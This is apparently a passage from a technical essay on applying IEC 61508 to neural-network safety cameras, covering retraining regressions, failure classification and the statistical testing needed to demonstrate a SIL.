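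Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 1,000 unusual kinds of approach, each making up one approach in a million, and that the developers collect 200,000 examples. Each kind has an 82% chance of being absent from the data, so about 820 will be missing. Together, these make up about 0.08% of approaches. To stay within the SIL 2 limit of one missed approach in ten million, the network would have to handle all but about one in 8,000 of these unseen approaches correctly. If the developers instead collected about 9 million examples, the unseen kinds would make up only about one approach in ten million, but even rarer kinds would still be missing from the data. More data also helps unevenly. ISO/IEC warn that reinforcing a model with known instances can steer it away from less frequent behaviour that is still real.

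The developers also lack a complete specification to correct the network against. *The Safety of Autonomy* explains that training gives a system experience of a task through data, so nobody defines its objectives directly. Anyone looking at the recorded frame can see that the network should have detected the worker. But no document gives the right answer for every possible picture, so the developers cannot tell when they have finished correcting the network. Some pictures, such as one of a worker's reflection in a polished panel, have no right answer until somebody makes a rule.

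Where a complete specification exists, training can remove nearly all errors. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained small networks to decide whether a radiotherapy planning request should go to automatic planning or to a physicist. Four written rules determined the correct decision from the eight quantities in each request. Three networks trained only on typical families of requests each made between 2,742 and 5,803 errors in testing. Three networks trained for longer, with added requests spread over the whole range of inputs, made 3, 1 and 0 errors on 416,809 test requests, excluding borderline cases. Nobody can write such a short set of rules for deciding whether a camera picture, with its many thousands of pixels, shows a person.

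Finally, corrections interfere with one another. According to ISO/IEC, engineers of conventional safety software usually design the measures against different risks not to interfere, so they can verify each measure separately. A network uses one set of weights for all risks, so training pictures that developers add to improve its response to kneeling workers also change its response to standing ones.

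### A worked example

A simple detector shows how this happens. It measures only the height *h* of a shape and its contrast *c* with the floor, multiplies each by a weight, and stops the blade if the sum reaches a threshold. The first training set contains no kneeling workers, and training produces the rule "stop if 2*h* + *c* is at least 20". After an incident, the developers add pictures of kneeling workers and retrain, which produces the rule "stop if *h* + 2*c* is at least 18". They compare the two rules on 1,000 pictures.

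| What the picture shows | *h* | *c* | Pictures | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing worker, bright clothes | 9 | 7 | 600 | 25, stops | 23, stops |
| Standing worker, dark clothes | 9 | 3 | 40 | 21, stops | 15, misses |
| Kneeling worker, bright clothes | 5 | 7 | 100 | 17, misses | 19, stops |
| Stack of boxes | 7 | 5 | 260 | 19, runs on | 17, runs on |

Retraining cut the error rate from 10% to 4%, but the detector now fails on all 40 pictures of standing workers in dark clothes, which the old rule classified correctly. In a factory where everyone wears dark overalls, the retrained detector would miss every standing worker.

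More training would not help. The boxes lie exactly halfway between the dark standing worker and the bright kneeling one in both height and contrast, so their score is always the average of those two workers' scores. Any weights and threshold that stop the blade for both workers therefore also stop it for the boxes. The developers could accept this and lower the new threshold to 15, which detects every worker but causes 260 needless stops. That is the better choice if missing one worker is worse than 6.5 needless stops, which it surely is.

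The example exaggerates the conflict, because a real network can compute more than a weighted sum of two measurements and could separate these groups easily. How often retraining breaks correct answers in practice has to be measured.

### Measured regressions

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of such cases in a test set, 4% in the example above. Yan and colleagues trained the same type of network twice on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The two networks had nearly the same error rate, 30.24% and 30.29%, but on 6.44% of the test images the first was right and the second was wrong. About a fifth of the second network's errors were therefore new. If the two networks had made their errors independently, about 21% of the images would have been negative flips, so the networks share many of their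 errors but far from all.

A better model does not avoid the problem. When ResNet-152 replaced AlexNet, an early and much less accurate image network, 3% of the images went from correctly to incorrectly classified. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that retraining on a larger dataset also improves overall performance but produces a high negative flip rate. According to *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024), an updated model may also fail under small adversarial changes to an input that the old model withstood.

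Developers can reduce these regressions. Yan and colleagues penalised the new network for departing from the old one's outputs, with extra weight on images that the old one had classified correctly. This lowered the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and left the error rate almost unchanged. Averaging the outputs of many networks lowered the negative flip rate to 1.70%, but needed 187 million parameters instead of 12 million. The only certain way to reach zero was to keep the old model. Other researchers made zero negative flips a strict constraint on training but, as *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) recounts, then relaxed it into one more quantity to balance against the rest.

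These networks were wrong on about 30% of images, too many for a network that controls a blade, so their negative flip rates do not carry over to a safety camera. Every negative flip is also an error of the new model, so the negative flip rate can never exceed the new model's error rate. If the retrained camera misses fewer than one approach in ten million, its negative flip rate is also below one in ten million. But retraining weakens the safety evidence, because the old network's test results and years of good service are a poor guide to which workers the new one will miss. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that engineers must revalidate the whole system after any retraining.

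### Targeted repair

Developers can try to change only the part of the network responsible for an error instead of retraining all of it. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods under the same conditions. Some retrain the whole model on selected or additional data, others change particular layers, and others look for the individual neurons at fault. Retraining the whole model worked best overall, and the methods became less effective as models grew. No single method gave the best repairs, improved accuracy and preserved robustness, fairness and the old model's correct answers. The study cites interviews in which practitioners said they didn't use these methods because they doubted their effectiveness and feared such side effects.

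More recent work has language models edit the weights directly. Nusrat and Nusrat planted flaws in 18 of their small clinical networks, for example by choosing training data that hid one of the four rules. They then gave a language model the written protocol and the raw weights, without any data or tools. It identified the broken rule in 16 networks and repaired all 16, changing a median of three parameters. This closely resembles debugging, but a repair counted as successful even if the network still erred on up to 5% of the affected requests, so success did not require eliminating the failure. The language model also cleared only two of five healthy networks without being pressed for a final answer, and the researchers conclude that the method cannot yet certify a network as correct.

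Results on image networks are weaker. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes networks damaged by training on photographs labeled with the wrong breed. A language model tried to repair them, given the damaged weights and a full description of the faulty training, and passed 13 of 36 scored cases. In one set of repairs, accuracy on the six breeds whose photographs had been mislabeled remained 29.9 percentage points below the healthy network's on average. Accuracy on the two breeds whose names had been given to those photographs ended up 8 points above the healthy network's.

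Some repair methods do come with a guarantee. *WARP* (2026) presents one for language networks that changes a single layer by solving an optimisation problem, with constraints that require the listed errors to be corrected and the listed correct answers to stay correct. The guarantee applies to the listed inputs, and the problem can become overconstrained as the list grows. The three-group conflict in the worked example is a small case of this, because no choice of weights satisfies all the constraints.

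Developers can often repair a particular error and occasionally prove that they have done so. But this work does not come close to removing all the errors in a large network, so the argument against the systematic label is factually correct on that point.

### Two readings of "can only be eliminated"

Whether those facts matter depends on what the clause requires. On a weak reading, a failure meets the clause if nothing other than a modification could eliminate it, even if no modification would. On a strong reading, there must also be some modification that would eliminate it. The argument against the systematic label works only on the strong reading.

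Everyday usage gives the strong reading some support. A doctor who says that only surgery can cure a disease implies that surgery sometimes does. The weak reading, that nothing except a modification can eliminate the failure, is also awkward because it is trivially true of a failure that nothing can eliminate. If exida is right that the standards committee assumed a change in design or procedure would fix a systematic failure permanently, the strong reading is probably closer to what the drafters had in mind.

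However, the surrounding text favours the weak reading. IEC's first note to the definition contrasts modification with corrective maintenance, which usually leaves the cause in place. In a draft of Part 4, IEC (1997) made the same contrast for software, which "is not capable of being maintained; rather, it is modified." The clause is apparently meant to separate failures that technicians can fix with an identical spare part from failures that will return until somebody changes something. It does not matter for that purpose whether the change always works.

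The strong reading would also contradict the rest of the scheme. Under IEC 61508, every failure is either a random hardware failure or a systematic failure. A software failure that persisted after every correction would be neither, because no hardware has degraded and no modification eliminates it. Systematic capability, which grades confidence on a four-level scale, would also have little point if developers could rely on eliminating every systematic failure. The IEC defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and has a separate term, residual risk, for the risk that remains after protective measures.

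Definitions elsewhere differ on elimination. Electropedia's entry in the IEC dependability vocabulary gives the same definition as ISO/TR 12489, which requires consistent failure under particular conditions and does not mention elimination. The process-industry standard IEC 61511 is stricter and refers to "removing the fault by a modification", wording that the blog post *IEC 61511 is Wrong About Systematic Failures* compares with that of IEC 61508. This wording assumes there is a fault to remove, but it is unclear what the fault would be in a network whose weights are exactly what training produced.

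On balance the wording of IEC 61508 supports the weak reading. The missed worker satisfies it, since replacing the camera with an identical one changes nothing and only new weights, a new sensor or a new procedure could help. (New weights do count as a modification of the software, because IEC include data in their definition of software.)

### One error and a class of errors

Even the strong reading requires only that each failure have some modification that eliminates it, not, as the argument assumes, that a single modification eliminate every failure. In the worked example, the new rule eliminates the misses of kneeling workers and the old rule eliminates the misses of standing workers in dark clothes, but no choice of weights and threshold eliminates both without stopping for boxes. Each of a network's errors could therefore be removable even though no design change removes all of them.

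Whether a design change can eliminate a failure depends on what counts as one failure. Nobody can eliminate a past event, so the word must refer to something that could recur. Suppose a machine uses a camera to detect people and stop a blade. If the failure is missing a person in one recorded frame, the developers can eliminate it by adding a line of code that stops the blade whenever exactly those pixels arrive. That change would be useless, because the camera will never record the same frame again. If the failure is missing any person at all, the machine would have to stop the blade at almost anything to eliminate it.

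The useful descriptions lie in between, such as "misses kneeling workers in dark coats". If retraining reduces these misses from 30 frames in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the machine is much safer, but the failure has not strictly been eliminated. Correcting the code that skips columns, by contrast, eliminates that failure completely. The strong reading would therefore exclude many machine-learning failures. The reply about single errors is logically sound, but it does not solve this problem in practice, because retraining will usually reduce a failure without eliminating it at the level of description that matters for safety.

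### Procedures and operating conditions

Besides changes to the network, the definition covers changes to operational procedures, documentation and "other relevant factors". IEC also defines the environment to include every relevant parameter that can affect functional safety. Narrowing the operating conditions therefore seems to count as a modification. If the factory in the worked example requires bright clothing near the machine, the new rule makes no errors on the remaining 960 pictures. Banning kneeling beside a live machine, or setting a minimum light level, would work in a similar way. ISO/IEC recommend setting the boundary of the operating domain as precisely as possible.

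Telling workers to wear bright jackets works only if they always do it, and some day one will forget. IEC's concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse covers this lapse, because it includes use that the supplier did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. Instructions to users also come last in the order of priority for reducing risk. A lamp that switches on with the machine is therefore a much better modification than a sign telling workers what to wear.

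By this reasoning, the factory could eliminate every failure of the camera by taking it down and fencing off the blade. If that counts as a remedy, the strong reading excludes no failures, and the argument against the systematic label fails. If it does not, the definition needs a limit on how far a modification may restrict the machine's use, and it has none. The weak reading needs no such limit, which is another reason to prefer it.

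### Whether ordinary software does better

Jones's comparison with ordinary programs also applies here. Nobody has shown that large conventional programs are free of faults, and correcting them introduces new errors too. IEC's 1997 draft already used the term "impact analysis" for working out how a change to one function will affect the others. If lingering errors and regressions meant that a failure was not systematic, many failures of ordinary software would not be systematic either.

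Hand-written rules can also have irreducible error. A programmer could have written the rule "stop if 2*h* + *c* is at least 20" after taking measurements by hand. It would miss the same workers, and engineers would readily call those misses systematic. The oil and gas report ISO/TR 12489, reproduced in *Random Failure*, an entry in the drilling-industry glossary IADC Lexicon, describes software bugs as existing faults that cause failures when the input data activate them. Read loosely, this description fits the hand-written rule and the trained one equally well.

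Engineers can trace the effects of a correction more easily in conventional software than in a trained network. A programmer who changes one line can usually find out which other parts of the program depend on it. When Nusrat and Nusrat retrained their flawed networks, retraining repaired every network but changed nearly every parameter, and Morikawa and Matsubara consider a fine-grained impact analysis of retraining impossible. Developers of conventional software may never remove every fault, but they can often show that a particular fault is gone and that the correction is confined to one place. Developers of a trained network can seldom show either. This difference is one of degree, and it concerns how failures are corrected more than whether they are classified as systematic.

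### The label without the remedy

The missed worker can therefore be a systematic failure even if no retraining will bring such misses to zero. Engineers normally infer from the label "systematic" that development techniques will keep a failure rare enough to leave out of the calculated failure rate. That inference is weaker if retraining leaves a steady remainder of missed workers, which the calculated rate would then omit.

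The label is also no longer useful for handling incidents. A manufacturer can usually respond to a conventional bug by correcting the code, testing the correction and closing the report. When a camera misses a worker, the manufacturer can retrain the network and show that it now detects that worker, but the report should arguably stay open because similar misses may continue at a lower rate and the new weights may have introduced others. If the camera is already in use, each retraining also raises the question of how much of its approval still holds.

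Braband and Schäbe, of Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that many machine-learning models are statistical models. They therefore propose reserving part of the budget for dangerous random failures to cover the model's remaining wrong answers. In the earlier example, the camera's hardware used 6 × 10⁻⁷ of the 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour that SIL 2 allows. That would leave 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for the network, or one missed approach in 25 million at ten approaches an hour.

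Counting the misses this way does not require reclassifying them as random hardware failures. Other engineers would put errors caused by a model's limited performance in a separate category. Braband and Schäbe's proposal keeps the existing budget, but it depends on a credible estimate of how often the network will miss someone, and the IEC holds that such estimates are generally unavailable for systematic failures.

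## Whether a systematic failure can be given a probability

A fixed network always gives the same output for the same picture, so the probability of a miss on any one picture is either 0 or 1. The estimate that Braband and Schäbe need may therefore seem impossible in principle.

IEC 61508's definitions nevertheless imply that systematic failures have a probability. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) points out that the standard defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its safety functions satisfactorily. Software safety integrity is the part of that probability that concerns systematic failures of software. Yet the standard never requires developers to demonstrate that probability for the software itself.

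### A fixed fault and an unpredictable input

The randomness comes from outside the network. Nobody can predict who will next approach the blade, what coat they will be wearing or what the light will be like, and the network gets some of the possible images wrong.

Ladkin (2015), in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, uses an urn of white and black balls to explain how a systematic failure can have a probability. Each ball represents one run of a program and is numbered to identify the input. It is white if the output was right and black if it was wrong. Common inputs have many balls and rare inputs have few. The balls never change color, so the same input always gives the same result. But the probability of drawing a black ball at random equals the share of black balls in the urn. If the person drawing puts each ball back and stirs the urn before the next draw, this probability stays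 the same and the draws form a Bernoulli process.

The failure probability is therefore the share of operating inputs on which the component fails, with each input weighted by how often it occurs:

*p* = Σ Pr(*x*) · 1[*f*(*x*) is wrong]

Here Pr(*x*) is the probability that input *x* arrives in operation, and the bracketed term is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right.

The value of *p* depends on the factory as well as the network. In the worked example with two measurements, the old rule missed 100 of 740 workers, so *p* was about 0.14, and the retrained rule missed 40, so *p* was about 0.05. In a factory where everyone stands and wears dark overalls, *p* would be 0 for the old rule and 1 for the retrained one.

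Multiplying *p* by the number of demands per hour gives a failure rate. Braband and Schäbe mention that the engineer Putzer has proposed a failure measure for AI, λ_AI, which is similar to a hazard rate but lacks a concise definition. This failure rate would be a natural candidate for that definition.

The idea long predates modern machine learning. According to Ladkin, software engineering researchers have developed it for over forty years, and assessors have used it successfully on the protection systems of British nuclear power stations. He also says it underlies work by Littlewood and Strigini, whose 1993 article examined how far statistics can support claims of very high dependability.

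In *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, Schäbe and Braband (2015) apply similar reasoning to failures over time. If a program contains many faults, and outside events trigger each one rarely, at irregular times and independently of the others, the combined failures approach a Poisson process with a constant average rate λ. The chance of no failure in *t* hours is then e^(−λ*t*). They note that Littlewood reached the same conclusion in 1975.

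Their example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine involved in at least six incidents of massive overdose between 1985 and 1987. One fault took effect only if the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Another occasionally made a variable overflow to zero, and the software then skipped its safety checks. Both faults were in the code from the start, but the failures seemed random to an outsider.

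A fixed network is in one respect better suited to this treatment than much conventional software. Ladkin requires a program to start every run from the same state, because anything left over from earlier runs could change the probability of failure. Ladkin and Littlewood report that the Linux kernel deliberately leaves some memory uninitialised to seed its random-number generator, which violates this condition. The camera's network processes every frame with the same weights and retains nothing from the previous frame.

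The resulting probability is a slightly different quantity from the average for the shutdown valve. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, a chapter on modelling software failures, explains that IEC 61508's PFDavg measures the fraction of time an item is unavailable and is designed mainly for hardware. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) adds that PFDavg includes the benefit of proof tests and diagnostics. Testing the camera every month would shorten the time it spends with a dead sensor, but it would not reduce the network's *p*. Engineers can still add the hardware's PFDavg to the network's *p* when both are small, because the blade keeps turning if either the hardware is dead or the network misses the worker.

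### How many tests without a failure

Nobody can calculate *p* from the definition, because nobody has a list of all possible pictures with their probabilities. Testers can estimate it by sampling. If the true probability of a miss is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests produce no miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3.0 / *p*

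The approximation holds for small *p*, because ln(1 − *p*) is then close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is −2.996. For 99% confidence the numerator is 4.6. The same steps with e^(−λ*t*) give a test time of 3/λ hours.

The 95% means that a camera that misses workers with probability *p* or more would pass the test at most one time in 20. It is not strictly the chance that the camera is good enough, which also depends on how likely a camera was to be good before the test.

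Each SIL covers a tenfold band, so the answer depends on which edge of the band the testers use.

| Level | Demands, upper edge | Demands, lower edge | Hours, upper edge | Hours, lower edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 300 | 3 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 3,000 | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ |

Testing the camera to the upper limit of SIL 2 takes three million hours without a miss, or 30 million approaches. That is about 340 years for one camera, or four months for a thousand. If hardware failures leave only 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour of the allowed failure rate for the network, the test time rises to 7.5 million hours.

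The Therac-25 would have failed such a test. Schäbe and Braband estimate that it had given about 50,000 treatments by the day before the first incident, and they count each treatment as an hour. That many hours without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is six times the maximum for SIL 1.

A camera's true miss rate also has to be far below the limit for the camera to have a good chance of passing. If the rate is half the limit, the camera has only a 22% chance of completing the test without a miss. If it is a tenth of the limit, the chance rises to 74%.

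One miss need not end the evaluation. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a blog post by an Analog Devices engineer, gives a formula based on the chi-squared distribution that allows for any number of failures. With one failure, the requirement rises from 3.0/λ to about 4.7/λ. The post reports that some engineers reject this approach for systematic failures and insist on fixing the cause and starting again. If the developers retrain the network after every miss, each retraining produces a different network and the count goes back to zero.

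### Braband and Schäbe's hours

Annex D, an informative annex to Part 7 of IEC 61508, contains a version of this calculation for software with a record of earlier use. It lists the failure-free history needed for each level (IEC, 2000). At 95% confidence, this runs from 3 × 10⁶ hours for SIL 1 to 3 × 10⁹ hours for SIL 4, the lower-edge figures in the table. Ladkin and Littlewood, who set out to replace the annex with something more helpful, use the upper-edge figures, from 3 × 10⁵ to 3 × 10⁸ hours.

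Braband and Schäbe give 3 × 10⁶ failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4. The SIL 1 figure matches Annex D, but Annex D requires ten times as many hours for SIL 4 as they give. Their SIL 4 figure instead matches the upper edge of SIL 4, and using the upper edge for SIL 1 would require only a tenth of the hours they give there. The two figures cannot follow from one convention, because the limits for SIL 1 and SIL 4 differ by a factor of 1,000 and the hours by only 100. Their 2015 paper gave 300,000 hours for SIL 1, which is consistent with their later figure for SIL 4. They took the newer figures from a 2018 handbook chapter, so the mismatch may be a copying error. Their conclusion that companies find it hard to accumulate so many hours holds under either convention.

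Anyone applying the table has to choose which edge to use. Analog Devices' engineer considers the lower edge conservative, but suggests it can be justified because the component under test is only part of the safety function, so it may be reasonable to allow it a tenth of the budget. This would suit the camera's network, which shares its budget with a sensor, a processor and a relay. The car standard ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence, which at a limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour reduces the requirement from 30 million hours to 12 million.

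Few specialists defend Annex D as it stands. In the slides *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin (2016) complained that the annex had not changed since 1997 and that it confused Bernoulli with Poisson processes. A message in the mailing-list thread *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* reports nearly universal agreement that the annex is not enough, but much disagreement about what to add. Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-7 ED3* lists a revised Annex D, with new wording, explanations and examples, among the main changes in the third edition of Part 7.

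### What the calculation assumes

The arithmetic is easy, but it depends on four assumptions that are difficult to satisfy: the test pictures come from the same distribution as the pictures in use, the tests are independent, somebody notices every failure, and the system stays the same.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs be identical, not just similar. They describe software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The operating records contain no such combination, so they show no failures. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces it, the software will fail there, although the inputs are otherwise the same. In a real case, the designers of Ariane 5 reused software from Ariane 4. The new rocket's greater horizontal acceleration produced a value the software could not convert, and the primary and backup computers both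 crashed.

The inputs in the new factory must be very similar to those in the test. Suppose a share δ of approaches in the new factory are of a kind that never occurred in the test. The probability of a miss can then be as high as *p* + δ. If the camera may miss only one approach in ten million, even one unfamiliar approach in a million could raise the probability of a miss to ten times the limit. The testers would need some other reason to trust the network on those approaches. The same problem arises if the factory changes after the test.

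The derivation above requires past and future pictures to come from the same distribution, but no picture has to recur, just as two handfuls of balls from the same urn need not have a ball in common. Ladkin and Littlewood suggest a stricter condition, that exactly the same inputs must recur, and they find it hard to see how anyone could show this for an operating system with a long log of inputs and timings. The difference matters for the camera, which practically never records the same frame twice.

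Independence limits what counts as a test. A worker's approach may last for 100 frames, but if the network misses him in the first it will probably miss him in the second. With *m* frames per approach and a correlation ρ between any two of them, the frames are worth about

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 frames and a correlation of 0.9, that is 1.1. The testers should therefore count approaches instead of frames, and even approaches can be too alike. If a maintenance crew in dark coats kneels beside the machine all afternoon, the misses will come in a burst, which a Poisson process with a constant rate does not describe.

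Unnoticed failures make a camera look safer than it is. When the camera misses a worker who pulls his hand back in time, nobody may record it. If people notice only one miss in ten, the chance of recording none in *n* tests is (1 − *p*/10)ⁿ, so ten times as many tests are needed for the same confidence.

Finally, the evidence applies to one version of the system. Under Annex D, assessors may add up operating hours from several sites only if the software version is identical and the patterns of use are similar. In most cases, Schäbe and Braband also treat a component as a different one after a bug fix.

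Testing a regular grid of inputs does not avoid these conditions. Annex D includes a formula for spreading tests evenly over the input space. For a shutdown function with two input variables and an accuracy of 1%, the formula gives 100², or 10,000 tests. For a small picture of 100 by 100 pixels, which has 10,000 variables, the number of tests is 100 to the power of 10,000.

Engineers disagree about how useful this is. One message in the mailing-list thread *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* says that most people in the discussion thought it implausible that companies would have enough good data even for SIL 2. Another engineer in the thread objected that software with a fatal flaw could run for a thousand years in one environment without a problem, and that an hour there therefore provides as much evidence as a thousand hours. He is right if the environment presents the same few inputs over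 and over. If it keeps presenting new ones, as a busy factory does, a longer run samples rarer situations and provides more evidence. He is also right that the evidence does not carry over to a different environment.

Ladkin's slides give a rough idea of where the method works. It suits the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, which must work 999 times in 1,000 and is needed less than once a year, but not the flight controls of airliners, because gathering the evidence would take the operating lifetime of a whole fleet. He credits this limit to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) and Butler and Finelli (1993). The camera falls between these cases. Its SIL 2 limit of one missed approach in ten million is strict, but it gets about 88,000 approaches a year.

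### Charging the network to the hardware budget

Braband and Schäbe illustrate their proposal with a classifier that measures a single number, *X*, and sorts objects into "left" and "right". The values of *X* follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) for each kind, and an object counts as "left" if *X* is at most a threshold *z*. If "left" means a worker and "right" means an empty floor, the probability of missing a worker is

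α = 1 − Φ((*z* − *m*) / σ)

where *m* and σ are the mean and standard deviation of *X* for workers, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

The developers do not know *m* and σ and have to estimate them from training examples. To be cautious, they replace each estimate with an unfavourable confidence bound, which is wrong with probability γ. At least one of the two bounds is wrong with a probability of at most 2γ. Treating every such case as a miss gives a total of α + 2γ. (Braband and Schäbe label their formula for the mean a lower bound, but their argument needs an upper one, as their text correctly states.)

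For SIL 1, the probability of failure on demand must not exceed 0.1. The paper allows 0.05 for the hardware and 0.05 for the algorithm, and divides the algorithm's share into α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125. For SIL 4, it states the limit of 0.0001 but does not give the calculation. Keeping the same proportions gives the following results.

| | SIL 1 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on demand | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
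| Hardware | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Algorithm, α + 2γ | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| α | 0.025 | 0.000025 |
| γ | 0.0125 | 0.0000125 |
| Threshold above the workers' mean, *m* and σ known | 1.96 σ | 4.06 σ |
| The same, estimated from 100 workers | about 2.6 σ | about 6.1 σ |

A higher threshold causes more needless stops. Suppose that pictures of an empty floor score on average six standard deviations above pictures of a worker, with the same spread. The camera then triggers a stop for about three empty pictures in 10,000 at the SIL 1 threshold, and for more than half of them at the SIL 4 threshold. Collecting more examples would reduce these stops, because with many thousands the threshold falls back towards 4.06 standard deviations.

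In the example, SIL 4 looks attainable with a modest amount of data almost entirely because the scores are assumed to follow a bell curve. A sample of 100 workers gives no direct evidence about events with a probability of 0.000025, so the formula extrapolates from the middle of the curve to its far end. If one worker in 1,000 wears a coat that puts his score far outside the curve, the camera will miss at least one worker in 1,000, which is 40 times the allowed α. A sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing no such worker. Without assuming a bell curve, the developers could instead run n tests without a failure, applying the same limit of 2γ to (1 − α)ⁿ. That would take 146 tests for SIL 1 and about 424,000 for SIL 4.

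Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes that the developers know the true model. They then challenge other researchers to find assumptions under which someone who has only a set of labelled points in two dimensions, and does not know how they arose, can make a safety argument that satisfies IEC 61508. If nobody can do this for two dimensions, they argue, at least some kinds of AI should not be used in safety functions.

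The sum α + 2γ also mixes two kinds of uncertainty. The first term concerns how often a camera misses workers, and the second concerns whether the developers were unlucky with their training examples. If they were, every camera they sell has the wrong threshold for its whole life. Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that γ needs a Bayesian interpretation, as a degree of belief about the true values. On that interpretation, the sum is a reasonable bound for the next demand, but it does not imply that misses will be spread evenly over the years. Random hardware failures across many units roughly are.

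Their reason for treating AI separately is less convincing. They describe its wrong answers as random failures caused by "random behavior of the software itself", in contrast to ordinary software, which engineers consider deterministic. But their own 2015 paper shows that ordinary deterministic software also fails at random times when its inputs are random, and the same is true of a fixed network. The better reason to include its misses in the budget is that nobody can show they are rare enough to leave out.

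Braband and Schäbe see two options for developers who cannot do the calculation. Developers can give the AI no critical task, so that it needs no SIL, or they can use a simpler conventional system with the required SIL to check the AI's decisions and block the dangerous ones.

### A sign detector for aircraft

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) does a similar calculation for a more realistic system. A camera on a taxiing aircraft films the area ahead, and a neural network looks for the "no entry" signs that mark restricted parts of an airport. If the system confirms a sign, it alerts the crew. The pilots remain the main safeguard, so Pai treats a failed alert as a minor hazard, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour, which is 100 times the upper limit of SIL 1.

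Pai calls the network both deterministic and systematic, because a given image always gets the same answer, right or wrong. He nevertheless models it as failing at random, and defines its failure probability over the inputs, as above. He proves that, for a classifier with two possible answers, this probability equals the generalisation error, which is the expected error rate on new inputs. Developers who measure the error rate on a representative test set are therefore already estimating *p*.

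The calculation starts from the safety target for the whole system. A fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to combinations of component failures, divides the target among the components. Pai includes the network's misses in the tree alongside random hardware failures, and acknowledges that this departs from conventional practice. The detector's share of the target is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

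The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six, so it takes seven misses to lose the sign. If the network misses each image independently with probability *q*, the chance of losing the sign is

Σ C(12, *i*) *q*^*i* (1 − *q*)^(12 − *i*), for *i* from 7 to 12

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. This reaches the target at *q* = 0.124. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image, at which the chance of losing the sign is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target. A network that misses one image in ten would be good enough for a system that misses one sign in 5,000.

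To check the rate per image, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a measured average is likely to stray from the true one. For a tolerance ε and a probability δ of exceeding it, the number of samples must be at least

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ = 0.001, this comes to 26,393 independent samples.

Pai notes, however, that 12 successive images of one sign are not independent. Glare that hides the sign in the first image probably hides it in the others. In the extreme case, where all 12 answers are always the same, a miss rate of 0.1 per image means missing one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target.

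Pai replies that the random model only sets the requirements, and that engineers must verify the finished detector with realistic, dependent data. He also argues that random behaviour lies between the ideal of a network that is always right and the worst case of one that is always wrong. A detector that meets the requirements would then meet the safety target too.

The first reply is reasonable, but the second does not work for the per-image requirement. Suppose glare affects 1% of signs, and the network misses those in 95% of images but misses all other signs in only 1% of images. Its average miss rate is about 0.02, far better than the required 0.1. Yet it loses nearly every sign in glare, or about 1% of all signs, which is 50 times the target. The per-image requirement is therefore useful for design but is not evidence of safety. Pai also requires engineers to meet the original limit for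 whole taxi operations, which by the 3/*p* rule takes about 15,000 independent sign encounters without a failure. This is feasible, mainly because the safety target is so lenient. Pai adds that the present requirements are too optimistic because they leave out false alarms and wrong classifications.

### The objection to random-failure methods

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, rejects this whole approach. Khlaaf mainly criticises the use of hardware-safety techniques, including fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis, which works through the ways each part can fail. Engineers know what a hardware part is supposed to do and have measured how often such parts break, whereas software failures are systematic and follow from the design. She therefore considers it technically infeasible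 to measure software safety through random failures, and thinks doing so does little to uncover the underlying design problems. She argues that machine-learning models have the same limitations and more, because they are non-deterministic, large and complex.

The argument from non-determinism is the weakest. A fixed network with a fixed configuration is deterministic, and even if a network were random, its failures would be no harder to count. Schäbe and Braband note that their model can treat random influences inside the software the same way as those from outside.

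Whether a failure probability can feasibly be measured depends on the required failure rate and the kind of system. Khlaaf is right that measurement is infeasible at the strictest levels, where nobody can collect enough failure-free hours, and for general-purpose language models, whose inputs have no settled distribution. Showing that a system meets a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands takes 3,000 representative tests, which is feasible for a camera with one task in one kind of factory. Khlaaf urges developers to define an AI system's operating conditions before they assess its risks, and measuring a failure probability requires the same definition.

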